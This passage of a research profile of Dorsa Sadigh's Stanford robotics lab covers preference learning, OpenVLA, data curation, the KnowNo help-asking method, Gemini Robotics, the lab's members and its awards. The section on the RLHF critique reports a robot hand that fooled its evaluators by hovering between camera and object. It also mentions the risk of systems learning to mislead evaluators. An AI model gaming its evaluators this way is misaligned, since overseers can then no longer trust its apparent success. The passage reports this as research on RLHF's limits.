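They compared the method with a strong alternative, which fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, on six simulated manipulation tasks. When the policies received exact positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the new method did better on five tasks. With camera images, the two performed about equally, though the new method did better on four tasks when each clip appeared in more comparisons. The new method trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while the alternative took 16.5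 hours and used 9.6 million.

A program that followed the regret model supplied the answers, so these tests could not show whether people judge that way. Results with real people were mixed. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons, the method clearly beat the next best on one (109.1 to 88.6) and did much worse than a competing method on another (48.3 to 76.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the latter dataset followed fixed rules, but real users may also depart from the regret model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), a paper by other researchers, takes the method as its starting point.

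#### What the new method leaves unsolved

Sadigh also co-wrote a broad critique of RLHF, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). It sorts the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, and separates those that better methods could fix from those that no form of RLHF can fully overcome.

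Contrastive Preference Learning removes RLHF's separate reward model and reinforcement-learning step, along with the errors that each introduces. It also replaces a doubtful assumption about how people compare behaviour with another that may not hold. But it depends on human judgement as much as RLHF does, so the problems with feedback remain.

Some of these problems arise because people cannot see enough. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand trained on comparisons made by people watching flat images. It learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the viewers could not tell the difference. A policy trained directly on the same comparisons would have the same incentive. Other problems persist even when people have all the information. In one study that the survey cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors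 in written summaries. Casper and colleagues consider such failures on difficult tasks fundamental, along with the risk that a system learns to mislead its evaluators. They consider the problem of choosing more representative evaluators fixable, but a new loss function does not fix it.

### General robot policies

LILA needed new demonstrations for every task. By 2024, many laboratories, including Sadigh's, were pooling their data to try to train one policy for many tasks and robots. Open X-Embodiment, the largest such effort, combined over two million trajectories from more than 70 datasets. DROID added demonstrations recorded in varied everyday settings, and Octo was an openly available policy trained on 800,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

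Many institutions worked together on these projects. Stanford ILIAD lists all three among its publications, and Sadigh was one of 18 authors on Octo and one of many more on Open X-Embodiment.

OpenVLA was a joint project too, led by Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and Siddharth Karamcheti, with Sadigh among the co-authors. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The group's most distinct contribution was Prismatic, the model of images and text on which OpenVLA builds, which Karamcheti, Sadigh and others had developed earlier. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes three parts:

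1. Two image encoders process the camera picture. One captures mainly what objects are, and the other where they are.
2. A small network converts their output into a form that a language model can process.
3. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, combines this with the instruction and produces the action.

A language model produces tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, so the team had to represent movements as tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers, and the team divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal steps. They then reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to these steps. The model learned to predict actions the same way a language model learns to predict the next word. Training on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment took 14 days on 64 processors.

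The main comparison was with RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. Across 29 tasks on two kinds of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher. It did clearly better on one robot and about as well on the other. RT-2-X remained better with objects and concepts that appear on the internet but not in the robot data, probably because it was trained on more internet data and continued to train on it. OpenVLA also had nearly three times as many demonstrations and cleaner data, so the result does not show that the smaller design is better in itself.

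Other laboratories could also adapt OpenVLA to new robots with limited computing power. Retraining 1.4 per cent of its parameters gave a success rate of 68.2 per cent, against 69.7 per cent for retraining all of them. But for narrow tasks with a single instruction, a smaller policy trained from scratch often did as well or better. OpenVLA was also slow, at about six actions per second, and usually succeeded less than 90 per cent of the time. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that many later systems used it as their base, and a successor, OpenVLA-OFT, improved both speed and success rate.

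### Choosing the training data

Training on pooled data requires deciding how much weight to give each dataset. OpenVLA used the dataset weights from Octo, whose developers had set them by rules of thumb that favoured varied datasets. OpenVLA still learned DROID's actions so poorly that the team dropped that dataset for the last third of training.

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *ReMix*, replaced such rules with an algorithm. It adapts a technique from language models that looks for the weights under which a policy would do worst and trains the policy to cope with them. Taken literally, this would give most weight to the noisiest data, because the policy always makes large errors there. The algorithm therefore compares the policy with a reference model trained beforehand:

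```
min over policy θ,  max over weights p:   Σ p_i · [ L_i(θ) − L_i(reference) ]
```

L_i is the error on dataset *i*. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two datasets. On the first, which is mostly noise, the policy and the reference both have an error of 0.90. On the second, the policy's error is 0.60 and the reference's is 0.50. Choosing the dataset with the highest raw error would select the first, where no policy can improve. Subtracting the reference's error from the policy's gives 0 for the first dataset and 0.10 for the second, so choosing by this difference would select the second.

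Robots differ in how they move, so the group also had to put their actions on a common scale and stop training early. Policies trained with the resulting weights outperformed those trained with uniform weights by over 40 per cent on average and those trained with human-chosen weights by over 20 per cent. Another version of the abstract gives these figures as 38 and 32 per cent, so the advantage over human-chosen weights is less certain than either figure suggests.

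Results from Sima and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology support the approach but show a smaller gain. Their version finds the weights with a small model of 15 million parameters. On 9,500 real-world episodes from Open X-Embodiment, it raised average success from 68.4 per cent with uniform weights to 76.2 per cent, a relative gain of 11 per cent. Their reimplementation of Re-Mix did about as well. Success on the worst dataset rose more, from 51.4 to 68.5 per cent, which fits a method designed around the worst case. Without the reference model, average success fell by 3.8 per cent and success on the worst dataset by 14.3 per cent.

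The test also addressed Re-Mix's main drawback, that it trains two large models before training the final policy. For a policy with seven billion parameters, this search took 192 processor-hours, while the small model took 11.

#### From datasets to single demonstrations

Re-Mix weights whole datasets, but a good dataset can contain clumsy demonstrations. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), Hejna, Sadigh and colleagues ranked the demonstrations individually. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in this case how much the robot's state reveals about the demonstrator's action:

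```
I(state; action) = H(action) − H(action | state)
```

H is again entropy. Suppose a demonstrator uses four actions equally often, so that H(action) is 2 bits. If the state always determines the action, the mutual information is also 2 bits. If the demonstrator is equally likely to choose either of two actions in each state, it falls to 1 bit. A demonstrator who only ever repeats one action scores zero. The measure favours demonstrations that are varied but consistent, because a policy can learn from them which action to take in each state.

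The group had chosen preference queries by their information gain, which is the same quantity calculated between a person's answer and the unknown weights.

Sima and colleagues report that this ranking produces consistent gains, but warn that such filtering can discard unusual tasks and make policies less robust. The formula can also miss a mistake that a demonstrator makes every time, because it rewards consistency. It therefore needs data in which most people do the task properly.

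### Has the group left human interaction?

By July 2026, Stanford ILIAD listed 30 papers dated 2025 or 2026 and one undated preprint. Sorted by title, most are about robot manipulation and robot learning:

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Undated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and robot learning | 13 | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| People as users, learners or sources of data | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Other machine learning | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

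The group still studies human interaction, but only a minority of its papers are now about it. The same sorting puts nine of the 16 papers from 2020 in this category, counting the one on influencing an air-hockey opponent, compared with seven of the 31 here. Titles are a rough guide, and a few papers could go in either of two rows, but moving them would not close the gap.

People's role has also changed. In three of the seven papers, people mainly supply training data. *RoboCrowd* (2025) explores crowdsourcing robot data, *RoboCade* (2026) explores turning data collection into a game, and *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compares ways of giving demonstrations. In the undated preprint, *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, the robots themselves collect data as they work in real-world settings, and this data is used to adapt the large models they depend on.

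The other four papers are closer to the group's original subject. *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) is a case study of Snoopie, a robot that sets the pace for people exercising. *ProVox* (2025) is about robots that adapt to a particular partner and plan ahead to help. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) is about using shared control to teach people. The fourth paper combines preference learning with language to give four-legged robots more expressive movements.

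*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2026) addresses a problem evident in the OpenVLA results. OpenVLA beat RT-2-X on average but lost to it on unfamiliar concepts, so a single success rate can hide the kind of novelty that a policy cannot handle. OpenVLA's developers had divided their tests into changes of appearance, position, shape and meaning, but results from different laboratories are hard to compare unless the laboratories use the same categories.

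## Members, Stanford posts, Google DeepMind and awards

Two students, Jensen Gao and Suneel Belkhale, led the work on the evaluation taxonomy. Gao is still in the group, while Belkhale completed a doctorate in 2025 and left for Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. Apart from Sadigh, the lab's *People* page now lists 12 doctoral students and one master's student. Six of the 12 have a second adviser at Stanford, so the group overlaps with other labs there. For four of them, that adviser is Chelsea Finn, a co-author of OpenVLA and of the 2020 paper on influencing a partner.

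The group grew to about this size in its first five years. Ten people have completed doctorates in it. The first, Erdem Bıyık, started in 2017, three more started in 2018, and all ten were students at the end of 2021. Some of today's students had probably joined by then too. Sadigh told Computer Vision News in 2021 that undergraduates also worked in the group. She said one of its most interesting questions was how conventions emerge when agents interact repeatedly.

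The Stanford ILIAD Lab's publication list includes five of the group's ten dissertations. Bıyık and Zhangjie Cao finished theirs in 2022, Mengxi Li and Minae Kwon in 2023, and Andy Shih in March 2024. The dissertations' subjects follow the change in the group's research, from learning preferences in Bıyık's to probabilistic inference with large models in Shih's. The list omits the dissertations of Belkhale and Siddharth Karamcheti, who graduated in 2025, and of Jennifer Grannen, Priya Sundaresan and Joey Hejna, who graduated in 2026.

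The same list gives the number of papers per year, leaving out dissertations:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 16 | 26 | 20 | 30 | 29 | 19 | 11 |

These figures overstate what the group produces alone. The list includes papers that Sadigh wrote with other laboratories, some of them without any of her Stanford students, and Open X-Embodiment counts as much as a paper by one student. One paper appears twice, as a preprint in 2024 and a journal article in 2026. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because papers come out months after the work and the list sometimes gives the acceptance date instead of the conference date.

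### Where former members went

The group also has three former postdoctoral researchers, Dylan Losey, Yuchen Cui and Shuang Li. Its page lists the next job each of the 13 took, though some may have changed jobs since.

| Destination | Former members |
|---|---|
| University faculty | Bıyık (University of Southern California), Losey (Virginia Tech), Cui (UCLA) |
| AI companies | Kwon and Shih (Anthropic), Sundaresan and Shuang Li (Google DeepMind), Hejna (Cursor) |
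| Robotics | Belkhale (Figure AI), Grannen (Walden Robotics), Karamcheti (Toyota Research Institute) |
| Finance | Cao (JQinvestments), Mengxi Li (Citadel Securities) |

Only one of the ten doctoral graduates, Bıyık, went straight to a faculty post, compared with two of the three postdocs. Grannen works at Walden Robotics, a new Toyota spin-out that makes factory robots with wheels instead of legs and launched with $300 million, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. Russ Tedrake, another co-author of OpenVLA, runs the company.

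The page also lists 22 former undergraduates, master's students, visitors and interns. At least 13 of them went on to doctoral programmes, including four at MIT.

### Posts at Stanford

Sadigh started at Stanford as an assistant professor of computer science and electrical engineering, according to her biography for Stanford's Rising Stars 2017 event. She is now an associate professor in both departments, a senior fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered AI, and a member of the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, according to her Stanford profile.

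Sadigh probably became an associate professor between 2023 and early 2025. Her biography for *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*, a workshop at a 2023 robotics conference, lists her as an assistant professor, and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute listed her as an associate professor by February 2025.

Stanford lists Sadigh as on partial leave from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2027 and gives no reason. In each of the three academic years before the leave, she taught Artificial Intelligence: Principles and Techniques in the autumn and Principles of Robot Autonomy II in the winter. For 2025–26, her profile lists only independent study, projects and practical training. She continues to supervise doctoral students.

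### Work with Google DeepMind

Sadigh has also worked with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since at least July 2023, when a paper she co-authored listed it as her only affiliation. LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, lists her as a visiting faculty researcher there. The directory imports its entries, so it is weak evidence for her exact title, but the papers clearly establish the collaboration.

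#### A robot that knows when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, July 2023), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, won the best student paper award at that year's Conference on Robot Learning. It addresses a weakness of robots that plan with language models. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the language model may confidently pick the metal one. The robot should ask which bowl to use, but it would be of little use if it asked about everything.

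Their system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is right and records the probability of each letter. Using single letters avoids the problem that the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

Language models are often overconfident, so a probability of 0.8 does not mean that the model is right 80 per cent of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how low a probability can be before the robot may safely ignore an option. The designer collects *N* example situations, labels the correct option in each, and chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. Write *f* for the probability that the model gives an option:

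```
score of example i:   κ_i = 1 − f(correct option)
cut-off:              q = the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest of κ_1, …, κ_N
options kept:         every option with f(option) ≥ 1 − q
```

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For example, with nine labelled situations and a failure rate of 20 per cent, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, since 10 × 0.8 is 8. If that score is 0.6, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.4. Given the vague instruction, the model might put 0.48 on the plastic bowl and 0.42 on the metal one. The robot would keep both options and ask which bowl the person meant. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probabilities might be 0.93 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

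The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has at least an eight in ten chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine example scores, in which case the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the language model is inaccurate, but with a poor model the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

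That version of the guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples a designer might collect. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, with 400 examples and a slightly adjusted cut-off, so that the target success rate holds with 99 per cent probability for the particular set collected. Tasks with several steps need a further change because the robot's early actions affect the situations it meets later. For these tasks, the method treats a whole sequence as one example and scores it by its least certain correct step.

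Ren and colleagues tested two real robots. A fixed arm sorted toy food according to someone's tastes, and a mobile robot picked up or disposed of objects in an office kitchen. The main alternative method added options in order of probability until their total probability passed a threshold. For a fair comparison, the team set that threshold so that both methods planned equally well in simulation.

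| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, 75% | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, 75% | Never asking | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
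| Kitchen, 85% | Never asking | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo met its planning target on both robots with 14 percentage points fewer requests for help, but in the sorting task the arm still needed help at some point in 92 per cent of trials. The team had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use might ask for help less often.

The kitchen results also show the limits of the guarantee. The robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, but real robots misidentify and drop things. In a test with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still reached its planning target, but only by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases, so a guarantee of success means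 little without the rate of help requests.

The method also relies on the person always answering correctly. In the sorting task, the team simulated a user who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, so the experiment could not show how people would react to a robot that stops at more than half of its steps. KnowNo determines only whether the robot should ask, and Ren and colleagues suggest combining it with the kind of active preference learning that Sadigh's group had developed.

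Industry now has the same aim. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, describes Walden's factory robots as able to keep learning in use and to ask for help when they need it, though they may not use conformal prediction.

#### Gemini Robotics

*Gemini Robotics*, a technical report from March 2025, presents two models built on Google's Gemini 2.0. One, Gemini Robotics-ER, reasons about images and space, for instance by pointing to objects or predicting a path for a gripper. The other, Gemini Robotics, is a vision-language-action model like OpenVLA. Sadigh is one of more than 100 authors, and the report does not specify each author's contribution, so the extent of her role is unclear. Anca Dragan appears in the acknowledgements.

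Part of the report concerns safety. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a set of questions that tests whether a model recognises physical danger. In one question, an 82-year-old reaching for a mug on a high shelf is told to balance on a chair. Gemini Robotics-ER, given a written set of safety rules, flagged the instruction as a violation and suggested asking someone for help or using a step stool with handrails. Recognising a danger in a written question is easier than avoiding one while moving, and the report refers only to initial assurances.

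The report also cites at least five works that Sadigh co-wrote, including OpenVLA and the evaluation taxonomy. Its author list gives a rough measure of how much her research and Google DeepMind's have overlapped. Five of the 30 papers that her group lists for 2023 have at least one other *Gemini Robotics* author. The figure rises to at least 14 of 29 for 2024, then falls to five of 19 for 2025 and one of 11 so far for 2026. A shared author does not always mean a joint project, because people change employers, but the rise in 2024 is too large to be explained by job changes alone. The 2025 paper on ranking demonstrations by mutual information has ten authors, eight of whom, including Sadigh, also worked on *Gemini Robotics*.

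The next report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (October 2025), does not list Sadigh as an author, but it cites a paper that she and Hejna wrote with Google DeepMind researchers. According to the references in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April 2026, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in July, and Gemini Robotics 2, also in 2026. It is unclear whether Sadigh was involved in these.

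### Awards and funding

Sadigh received three of her awards in 2020, according to Stanford ILIAD's news log. Innovators Under 35 gives the year and reason for a fourth. Her biographies show only that she had the others, except the DARPA award, by 2023. The DARPA award probably came later, because it is missing from her 2023 workshop biography but appears in an undated one from the IEEE Control Systems Society.

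| Date | Award | Awarding body | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | CAREER award | US National Science Foundation | Funds research and teaching by early-career faculty |
| February 2020 | Gilbreth Lecture | US National Academy of Engineering | Honours young engineers with an invited lecture |
| October 2020 | Early Career Award | IEEE Technical Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems | "contributions to the theory, design, and implementation of human cyber-physical systems" |
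| 2021 | Innovators Under 35 | MIT Technology Review | Her use of simulation to teach robots to work better with people |
| By 2023 | Sloan Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Supports promising early-career researchers |
| By 2023 | Young Investigator Award | US Office of Naval Research | Funds research by early-career faculty |
| By 2023 | Young Investigator Award | US Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Funds research by early-career scientists |
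| By 2023 | Fellowship | Okawa Foundation | Supports research on information and telecommunications |
| By 2023 | Early Academic Career Award | IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | Honours early contributions to robotics |
| Probably after 2023 | Young Faculty Award | DARPA, the US defence research agency | Funds research by early-career faculty |

The Gilbreth Lecture, the two IEEE awards and Innovators Under 35 are honours for past work. The awards from the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Air Force and DARPA are grants, which reviewers judge mainly on a proposal for future research. The Sloan and Okawa fellowships fall in between, since they reward promise and fund research. Three of the four grants come from the US military. Military funding is common in American robotics and does not by itself mean that the research has a military use.

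Sadigh's military funding dates back to her doctorate, when she won a graduate fellowship from the US defence department in 2013. She also won one from the National Science Foundation that year. Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department gave her awards in 2011 and 2016, and she held a Google scholarship in 2016. Her students Kwon and Mengxi Li won a Qualcomm fellowship in 2019.

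Acknowledgements in papers are less certain evidence of Sadigh's funding. Ren and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation for a CAREER award and the Office of Naval Research for a grant, and both match entries in the table. But they do not name the holders, and the paper has Princeton co-authors, so either could belong to someone else.

### Links with AI safety organisations

In May 2020 Sadigh spoke at an AI safety workshop at NASA's conference on formal methods. In June she gave a plenary talk at the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre that works on keeping AI systems beneficial to people. She spoke about how to describe human-robot interaction mathematically, using tools from learning and control.

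Talks like these are a weaker connection than a post or a grant. Her part in the 2023 critique of reinforcement learning from human feedback was more substantial. She wrote it with Dragan, Bıyık and safety researchers from several institutions.
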